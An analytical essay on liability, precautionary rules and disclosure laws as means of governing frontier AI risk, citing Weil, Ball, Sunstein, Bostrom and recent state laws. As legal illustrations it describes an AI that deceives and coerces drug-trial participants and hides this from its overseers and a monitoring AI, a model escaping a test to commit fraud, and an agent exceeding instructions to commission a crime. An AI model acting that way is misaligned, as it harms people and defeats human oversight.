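In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover it nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. Weil concedes that this is a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. The insurer would in effect be a private licensing body with its own money at risk, though only up to the limit of the policy.

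Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover the whole loss. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy insurance and capped their liability. Today an operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that total, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims.

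The scheme gives victims a fund, and after a serious accident they don't have to prove negligence. But it is a weak deterrent. If an operator's own contribution is at most $166 million, halving a 1 in 10,000 risk saves it only about $8,300 in expected payments. Because each company can lose money through another's mistake, however, they have a reason to watch one another, and after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident they set up their own inspection institute. The United States still relies mainly on licences and government inspectors to keep reactors safe.

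Weil thinks this is the wrong model for AI. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can rely on rules and use liability only to compensate victims. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe, which would push them to find out. But developers can't bear that risk, as Weil recognises in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

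### Damages for near misses

He proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, courts would add punitive damages on top of compensation to reflect the harm that did not happen.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from its human overseers and a less capable AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

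If a near miss were certain, and the developer in the release case would then owe $1 billion without the precaution but $500 million with it, the precaution would be well worth its $200 million cost. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* aims for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. If only one such release in ten led to a near miss, courts would therefore have to award $10 billion each time. If fewer than one in fifty did, the award would exceed the developer's $50 billion in assets, which would again limit what it could pay. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly when near misses are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

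Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making large ones less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would tie the award to how closely the risk of the small harm is correlated with the catastrophic risk. For example, making a system more honest reduces the risk of both a fraudulent drug trial and something worse, while stopping it from running drug trials reduces only the first risk. A court would need to be able to distinguish between these two kinds of precaution.

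American law is another obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, though Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of recklessness. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in Weil's example the multiple is 200. States could not remove that limit, although a legislature might avoid it by turning the payment into a civil penalty.

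The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. If it had chosen 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have been a tenth as large, and it is hard to see what evidence would show which figure was right. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and that they do so without the evidence a failure provides. The jury does know more, but a regulator who only has to decide whether a risk is too high can often manage with a rough estimate, whereas an error in the jury's figure could cost one side billions of dollars.

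### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The rule's best-known source is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused mine shafts into Thomas Fletcher's colliery. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable because people who collect something dangerous on their land for a "non-natural" use do so at their own peril. English judges have since confined the rule to rare cases.

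American courts have made more use of strict liability for dangerous activities. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarizes the law of injuries in its Restatements of Torts, which apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. The second Restatement lists six factors for courts to weigh, including the size of the risk, whether reasonable care could eliminate it, and the activity's value to the community. Under the third Restatement's simpler test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

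Frontier AI development could meet the first condition if Weil is right that nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe. In the release case, a risk of 25 expected deaths remains after the developer takes both precautions the Hand formula requires. A real developer would deny that its model carried any such risk, or argue that an accident could happen only if someone was careless. A similar argument succeeded in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), where the court refused to apply strict liability to shipping a toxic chemical by rail because careful handling would have prevented the leak.

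The second condition is harder to meet. Only a few companies train frontier models, but the third Restatement's commentary treats supplying gas and electricity as common usage even though few companies do it, and consumer chatbots now look rather similar. American courts have also refused to treat gun manufacturing as abnormally dangerous, reasoning that the harm comes from the use of guns rather than their manufacture.

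Asking whether AI development as a whole is abnormally dangerous therefore seems a mistake. Strict liability fits best where a developer trains or runs a system that it can't reliably control and the system itself does the harm. Even Ball (2025), who opposes most liability for frontier developers, agrees in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

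Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm that occurs even when it has taken reasonable care, which might persuade it not to release the technology at all. Weil points out that it would also reward developers for inventing new precautions, while negligence law only pushes them to adopt established ones. And courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that few judges understand.

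Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that strict liability discourages a release only when the risks exceed the expected benefits, but that is true only if the developer receives the benefits. Suppose a release would bring the world $3 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm, but would earn the developer $800 million. A developer liable for all the harm would cancel the release, and the world would be $2 billion worse off. Weil would rather subsidise useful work directly than excuse developers from paying for harm, which is sensible if governments can recognise useful work in advance.

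### What users and modifiers do

Many of the harms people fear from AI, such as a terrorist attack with an engineered virus, would require a person to cause them deliberately. Courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrongdoing, but sometimes do when the first person had control over the wrongdoer. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders at an island camp slipped away while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the guards could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, because they were in charge of the offenders and could foresee the damage an escape would cause.

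Ball thinks that AI developers should not be liable in tort, the civil law of wrongful injury, for what their customers do. He compares AI to the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also imagines a world in which humans have the minds of apes until someone discovers and sells spring water that gives them intelligence. He thinks it would be absurd to hold the seller liable for everything people then did with their intelligence. Liability depends on what a company could reasonably foresee, and people can misuse intelligence in almost any way, so Ball doubts that courts could separate foreseeable misuse from the rest.

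Ball also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from the Chinese start-up Monica, worried people because it had few safeguards. It ran on models made by Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused an accident, he thinks Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed.

The telephone comparison understates how much control AI developers have. A phone company can't make its wires block fraudulent calls, but developers do train models to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how customers use them. Ball himself includes such safeguards among the tasks for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility. A duty limited to those safeguards would not make the developer responsible for everything its customers did. A court would ask whether the developer had left out a filter or check that cost less than the expected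 harm it would have prevented.

Developers have less control over a model once someone else modifies it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how modifiers can increase the danger, sometimes unintentionally, by making a model more capable or removing its safety features. A modifier may not know enough about the original model to spot the danger, and the original developer can't predict every modification. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to make original developers guard against dangerous modifications. They would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Clarifying how tort law applies to modifiers would be simpler, but might not be enough. Many modifiers are individuals or small firms, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter them even less than it deters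 a developer with $50 billion.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up nearly all control over how the model is used. Ball argues that any liability system would in practice hold such developers strictly liable, since they could always have had better safeguards by keeping the weights private. The Hand formula avoids this result because it counts the lost benefits of open publication as part of the burden of keeping the weights private. Under the formula, though, the developer's most important decision about precautions is whether to publish the weights.

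Some harms are too indirectly caused for a court to hold a developer liable. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, a Chinese company learns from it, and this puts pressure on OpenAI to hurry, so OpenAI releases something dangerous. No court could plausibly hold Meta liable for that. Weil takes this as a reason to regulate the open publication of models directly.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also do harm that no human intended. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses an agent that goes beyond its user's lawful instructions and hires people online to carry out parts of a crime. There may be nobody to convict, because the workers don't know they are taking part in a crime and the agent is not a legal person. As a partial solution, Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems harm the public. The problem is smaller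 in civil law, because a victim can prove negligence without proving that anyone intended the harm. The victim could argue, for instance, that the developer built an agent that was too willing to take risks. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn developers that reckless agents can expose them to legal as well as moral liability.

### Certification in exchange for immunity

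Ball proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards for AI. A developer could volunteer for certification and yearly audits by one of these bodies, and in return it would be immune from tort claims over its customers' misuse. It would lose this immunity if it acted deceitfully, recklessly or with gross negligence.

Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient body. Ball responds that the commission could withdraw a negligent body's licence. Every developer that the body had certified would then lose its immunity, including those that had done nothing wrong. He admits that this is a blunt instrument. The commission might therefore hesitate to use it.

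The bargain is better for harms larger than the developer could pay for. Suppose the accident in the release case would come from misuse. A developer with $50 billion in assets faces expected payments of only $5 million for it, so the public loses little deterrence by granting immunity, and an audit that cut the risk by just 1% would prevent $10 million of expected harm. The threat of a lawsuit does deter smaller accidents, because the developer can pay for them. Ball considers ending or weakening the immunity when property damage exceeds, say, $500 million. That would restore the deterrent for accidents costing between $500 million and the developer's total assets, but add little for larger ones.

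### Lawsuits and the Senate draft

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts, following a suit by Florida in June. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion. They also allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate protections.

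The states are relying on consumer protection law, accusing OpenAI of misleading customers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. Ball's immunity would not have stopped them, since it does not affect consumer protection law. When a state sues, it also matters less that individual victims may lack the money or evidence to go to court. But a law against misleading customers is a poor way to protect people who never bought the product or relied on the company's claims about it. Some of the states' demands go much further than honest labelling. They ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, which would put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug licensing does.

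A month earlier, senators had been discussing a duty of care specific to AI developers. Rozen (2026) reported on 11 September, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also considering a power to block dangerous models, and developers could challenge a block in federal court.

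Officials could enforce this duty before anyone was hurt, so it would not depend on a developer's ability to pay afterwards. That makes it closer to regulation than to the duty in *Donoghue v Stevenson*. However, Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. American tort law is mostly state law, so if Congress drafted that part broadly, a law creating a federal duty of care could block negligence claims.

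The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Trump suggested at about the same time that he would not sign new rules for AI. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Cruz said his committee could take up a bill only after the November election. Hashim and colleagues did not include the draft among the three serious frontier AI bills they counted on 4 December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse. A House Democrat has separately drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans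 To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### Whether courts are too late and too vague

Ball objects that if the United States relies on liability, judges and juries with no expertise in AI will write the country's first real AI safety standards, and what those standards cover will depend on which cases happen to come to court. Even then, the courts may resolve little, because most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, which sets no precedent, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half the money reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, liability became so unpredictable that some makers of vaccines and aircraft could not afford insurance or could not get it at all. Van der Merwe and his co-authors add that tort law may change too slowly to keep up with AI.

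Weil replies that developers respond to the damages they expect to pay, so the law can influence them long before a court awards any. Legislators could announce the rules in advance instead of leaving judges to work them out case by case. Strict liability would also remove much of the vagueness, because nobody would have to guess what a jury would consider reasonable.

Some vagueness in the duty of care is also useful, because it lets courts take new technology into account. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for losing two barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but Hand ruled that a whole industry could be negligently slow to adopt a new device. A detailed rule written ten years earlier would not have mentioned radios, and a detailed list of AI safety tests would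 probably become outdated faster.

These replies are persuasive for frequent injuries that developers can afford to pay for, such as those the states attribute to ChatGPT. But in the release case, even a developer that knew the rules perfectly would still weigh a $200 million precaution against a $2.5 million saving.

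## Precautionary rules when the danger is uncertain

Courts respond to harm that has already happened, and the Hand formula needs a probability. Precautionary rules apply when a new technology has not yet injured anyone and nobody can reliably estimate the probability that it will. These rules entered environmental law from West Germany in the 1970s, and they appeal partly because of past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger while nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time scientists did, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

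### Harm, evidence and response

A precautionary rule specifies how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what response follows. Governments adopted the best-known rule, Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, at a United Nations conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger one, the Wingspread statement, at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998.

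| | Rio Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Less than full proof of cause and effect |
| Response | Governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |

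Principle 15 and the Wingspread statement require similar evidence of danger but very different responses. Under Principle 15, governments can't cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay, but they can still refuse to act because a measure costs too much. The Wingspread statement calls for action, even against harms that are neither serious nor irreversible. It also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people at risk and considers every alternative, including doing nothing.

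Weak versions of the precautionary principle permit restrictions, while strong versions require them or reverse the burden of proof. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, uses law professor Richard Stewart's scale of four versions. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether an AI model could help a novice make a pathogen. Under the first and weakest version, a regulator could restrict the model despite the uncertainty. The second would add a margin of safety, keeping the model's abilities well below the level at which anyone had found danger. The third would require the developer to use the best available safeguards, and the fourth would ban the release. The developer could avoid the last two only by showing that the model posed "no appreciable risk".

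Sunstein considers the weak versions of the precautionary principle truisms, since people wear seat belts without proof that they will crash. But in a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure the problem was real. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that even a weak rule restricts how governments decide, because it bars them from using methods that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A cost-benefit analysis that can't begin without numerical probabilities would be one such method.

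Reversing the burden of proof requires a developer to prove its product safe only to some threshold, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and most of the practical disagreement is about where to set it. Critics often take the reversal to require proof of absolute safety, which nobody can give. Requiring thorough testing and a reasoned case for safety would not amount to a ban, but requiring statistical proof that a catastrophe is very unlikely would, since no AI developer has enough past releases to supply it. Reversing the burden also gives developers a reason to look for dangers, whereas a company that can sell anything until someone proves it harmful may prefer not to know.

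### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein argues that a strong rule, taken literally, gives no guidance at all. His argument runs as follows:

1. A strong rule requires governments to restrict anything that poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the restriction is expensive.
2. Restrictions themselves pose possible risks to health, safety or the environment.
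3. The rule therefore forbids the restriction as well as the activity.
4. Doing nothing leaves the original risk in place, so the rule forbids that too.

The first premise defines the target, but the argument depends mostly on the second, which Sunstein supports with a long list of cases. Strict testing keeps bad drugs off the market but also delays good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When American regulators tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes also caused cancer. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that a strict and costly limit on arsenic in drinking water would close local water systems and lead people to dig private wells with even more arsenic.

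Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find the rule helpful even if it forbids everything. People notice the losses a new technology might cause more readily than the benefits they would miss without it. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Because they consider only some of the risks, the rule seems to them to favor a particular course of action.

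Sunstein's objection works against the Wingspread statement, which covers any harm, but less well against rules that cover only grave harms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein assumes any risk can trigger a precautionary rule and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. In many historical cases, these risks were far from equal. A ban on asbestos in 1930 would have made buildings more expensive and perhaps more flammable, but it would hardly have killed as many people as asbestos did.

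Steel thinks a higher threshold is not enough, because the contradiction returns if a precaution's own dangers also reach it. He also rejects the reply that governments have a stronger duty to avoid doing harm than to do good. Passing a regulation is a government action, so any deaths it causes would be harm the government had done.

### Gardiner's limits on the worst-case rule

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) begins with a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Without limits, the rule is far too cautious. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible 8 extra points to avoid losing a single one. Gardiner therefore applies it only under conditions that he takes from John Rawls, the political philosopher:

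- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic possibilities.

The rule does not apply to the release case, where the probability is known. A pause in AI development is a better test of the rule. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and none did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since called for governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

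Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction, but extinction would certainly be unacceptable. Many researchers consider a catastrophe realistic. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

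The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and that such cures would give them 1,400. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises their life expectancy when

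(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If success raised the 40 years only to 60, the limit would fall to 33%. Someone who is terminally ill would also dispute that a pause guarantees an acceptable minimum.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. Anyone who also cares about later generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent all those future lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom's figures show that a pause has victims too. If a six-month pause delayed the cures by six months, about 31 million people would die in the meantime, though even superintelligence could not have saved them all.

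Gardiner's rule therefore supports a pause only if people agree that they can do without the gains for as long as it lasts, and if the pause would prevent the catastrophe, which a pause by one company would not guarantee. Steel objects that the conditions leave only easy cases, in which many other decision rules would lead to the same choice. The rule gives little guidance when a precaution means giving up a lot and might fail, as is true of a pause in AI development.

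### Steel's consistency test

Steel proposes that precautions be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that if several precautions are consistent, governments should choose the least costly. The consistency requirement could rule out defending the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a precaution against weapons of mass destruction. Wars can cause catastrophes too, so the principle could not justify the invasion if every version that supported it would also have recommended against it.

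A precautionary rule might require governments to restrict any activity that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Such a rule would support restricting the development of frontier AI models. It may also count against a pause by a single country, since less careful developers elsewhere could overtake that country and cause the catastrophe. A pause that all the leading countries joined and could verify would avoid that problem, but opponents might still argue that it would leave people exposed to other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic that better AI could have helped to stop.

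Steel's procedure can deal with this. Governments first choose a level of safety, then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that doesn't make the rule contradict itself. If the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is better than the evidence that a pause could, then under a somewhat higher standard the rule would recommend the pause without also recommending against it. If the evidence is equally good on both sides, no standard will count one risk and exclude the other. If mandatory tests, or limits on capability growth like those in the SAFE AI Act, achieved the same safety as a full stop, efficiency would favour them.

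This answers Sunstein's charge of incoherence, although much still depends on the judgment of whoever compares the evidence. Gardiner's and Steel's rules can also require more caution than ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, and *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* describes problems with such rules.

### More's proactionary principle

The futurist Max More argues in *The Proactionary Principle* that the burden of proof should fall on those who want restrictions. He wrote the principle after a 2004 conference of people who favoured rapid technological progress. He argues that wide use of the precautionary principle in the past would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. More allows proportionate restrictions when a harm is both severe and reasonably likely. He says governments should count the benefits lost through a restriction and treat natural and technological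 risks alike. A revised version from 2005 adds that every decision should come with a trigger for reconsidering it.

Much of this is sensible. Sunstein also wants lost benefits to be counted, and a review date would stop temporary restrictions from becoming permanent merely because nobody looked at them again. People also learn about a technology by using it, as More says.

But More's principle works badly for rare catastrophes. He would consider restrictions only if an impact has "significant probability", and 1 in 10,000 may not count. If it doesn't, a government could not make the developer in the release case take even the precautions required under the Hand formula. He would also deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, yet the first catastrophe of any kind is hypothetical until it happens. He prefers compensation and repair to prohibition, but if a release killed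 a million people, no developer could compensate their families.

In a 2023 article, More applied his outlook to AI. Wood (2023) objected in *The rise of AI* that the article implied only two choices, to stop advanced AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. A developer can also wait and find out more.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a release has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth +10, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it is worth −50. Releasing now is worth

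0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

A year's research would reveal whether the technology is safe, but the delay would reduce the gain from a safe release to 9. The developer would cancel a dangerous release, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1.

Waiting is worth about twice as much as releasing now, even though the release is probably safe, because waiting gives up an expected gain of 0.9 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

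If the year teaches nothing, the developer faces the same gamble as before with a smaller prize.

| | Safe (90%) | Dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Wait a year and learn the answer | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing and release | 9 | −50 | 3.1 |

A year's delay can be worthwhile even if the research might not settle the question. If the probability that it does is *q*, waiting is worth 3.1 + 5*q*, which exceeds 4, the value of releasing now, whenever *q* is above 18%. Waiting can also be worthwhile if the answer takes several years. If each further year reduces the benefit by another point, waiting five years for a certain answer is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, still better than releasing now, but waiting six years is worth only 3.6.

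The result also depends on the harm being irreversible. Suppose the developer could recall a dangerous product early enough to limit the loss to 5. Releasing now would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, slightly more than waiting. So the calculation supports More's advice to learn by doing when a mistake is easy to undo, and caution when it isn't, as with a model whose weights anyone can copy.

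Bostrom finds a similar pattern in a more detailed model where the risk from superintelligence falls gradually as safety research advances. A short wait is enough if the research is very fast, while if it is very slow, waiting gains little and people keep dying of other causes. The best wait is longest when research moves at a moderate speed, but even then it is under ten years for most of the starting risks he considers. If the initial risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch. He suggests developers might move quickly until they have a very capable system, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers could study the actual system during the pause, which would probably teach them more than a pause years earlier, if the system is safe to keep in a laboratory.

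A developer may refuse to wait even when waiting would be better for everyone. If a competitor would use the year to take most of its customers, the developer's gain from a safe release might fall from 10 to 4 instead of 9, making waiting worth only 3.6 to the developer. Most of the loss of 50 would also fall on other people, so the developer has even less reason to wait.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

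Biologists have delayed research because of an uncertain danger. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He postponed part of the work after colleagues warned that altered gut bacteria might escape from the laboratory and spread cancer.

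In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill, and the scientists acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

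About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with graded containment. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed special laboratories, and often bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The participants advised against a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded. That year the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also set up a citizens' board to examine the risks. As experiments continued without accidents, the NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s it exempted most experiments.

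The moratorium lasted about seven months. It taught scientists little about the danger, because nobody was doing the experiments, but it gave them time to agree on containment. They learned most about the danger afterwards, by doing the experiments in conditions where a mistake was unlikely to spread. The moratorium delayed the benefits only slightly, if at all. American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982.

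The lack of an accident doesn't show that the precautions were unwise, though James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the whole alarm was a mistake. In the worked example, waiting is the right choice even though the technology turns out to be safe nine times out of ten. The containment may also have prevented accidents, so it is hard to know how safe the early experiments would have been without it.

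The biologists had some advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the experiments, no company was yet selling products made this way, and the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored its rules. A single AI company can delay its own work, as Anthropic has announced it will do with its next model, but it has no comparable power over its competitors.

### Whether international law already requires precautions

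Governments have some power over developers, and Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to use it. They maintain that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and now covers threats to humanity's existence as well as to the environment. Human rights law also requires states to protect life. Druzin and colleagues conclude that because experts cannot rule out that AI will cause human extinction, states must act to reduce the risk without waiting for scientific certainty.

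Courts have supported the claim about the right to life. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities had done too little about the danger from a rubbish tip, where a methane explosion killed 39 people living nearby. However, experts had warned the authorities two years earlier that methane at the tip could explode, so the court did not need to decide what states owe people when the danger is uncertain.

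The precautionary principle would have to fill that gap, but its legal status is uncertain. Sunstein quotes two lawyers who wrote in 1997 that opinion was divided on whether it had become binding custom. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards making it part of customary law, but did not find that it already was. The United States has long resisted any general precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues themselves accept that lawyers still debate its exact content.

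Which version of the principle is law also matters. Under Principle 15, which deals with the environment, states need only take cost-effective measures, according to their capabilities. A government could plausibly say that it could justify only voluntary safety tests. A version that required action against any risk of extinction above zero would be harder to evade, but Sunstein's objection would apply to it. A government could argue that halting AI also carries some risk of extinction, for instance by leaving humanity less able to stop a pandemic.

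## Published safety rules, incident reports and outside audits

A government that doesn't know how dangerous a technology is can at least make the developers explain what they are doing about the danger. Under this norm, developers write and publish their own safety rules, report accidents to the authorities and let outsiders check whether they follow the rules.

Under published safety rules, the developer decides for itself which precautions are reasonable, whereas a licence would require prior permission and a duty of care would leave that decision to a court. Suppose a developer publishes a rule against releasing anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The release case, where the chance is 1 in 10,000, complies with that rule, but it would break one that set the limit at 1 in 100,000.

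### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first American law of this kind. New York passed its RAISE Act three months later, then amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in mid-2026.

All three laws cover models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, and they put most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduce that risk, protect the model's weights and use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every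 three months.

Under the laws, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the laws set no minimum probability for a material risk. The developer in the release case could argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance is too low to be material.

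The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and audits, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
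| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a developer can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without first filing a disclosure statement, which is registration rather than licensing. New York's statement must identify the company, its owners and contacts for officials, but the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

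The penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

### What the published rules can leave out

None of the three laws requires the published rules to be adequate. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each listed subject, and a developer could comply with a framework that accepted a very high risk as long as it published and followed that framework. The yearly audit in Illinois will check compliance with the framework requirements, so a company could pass by consistently following weak rules.

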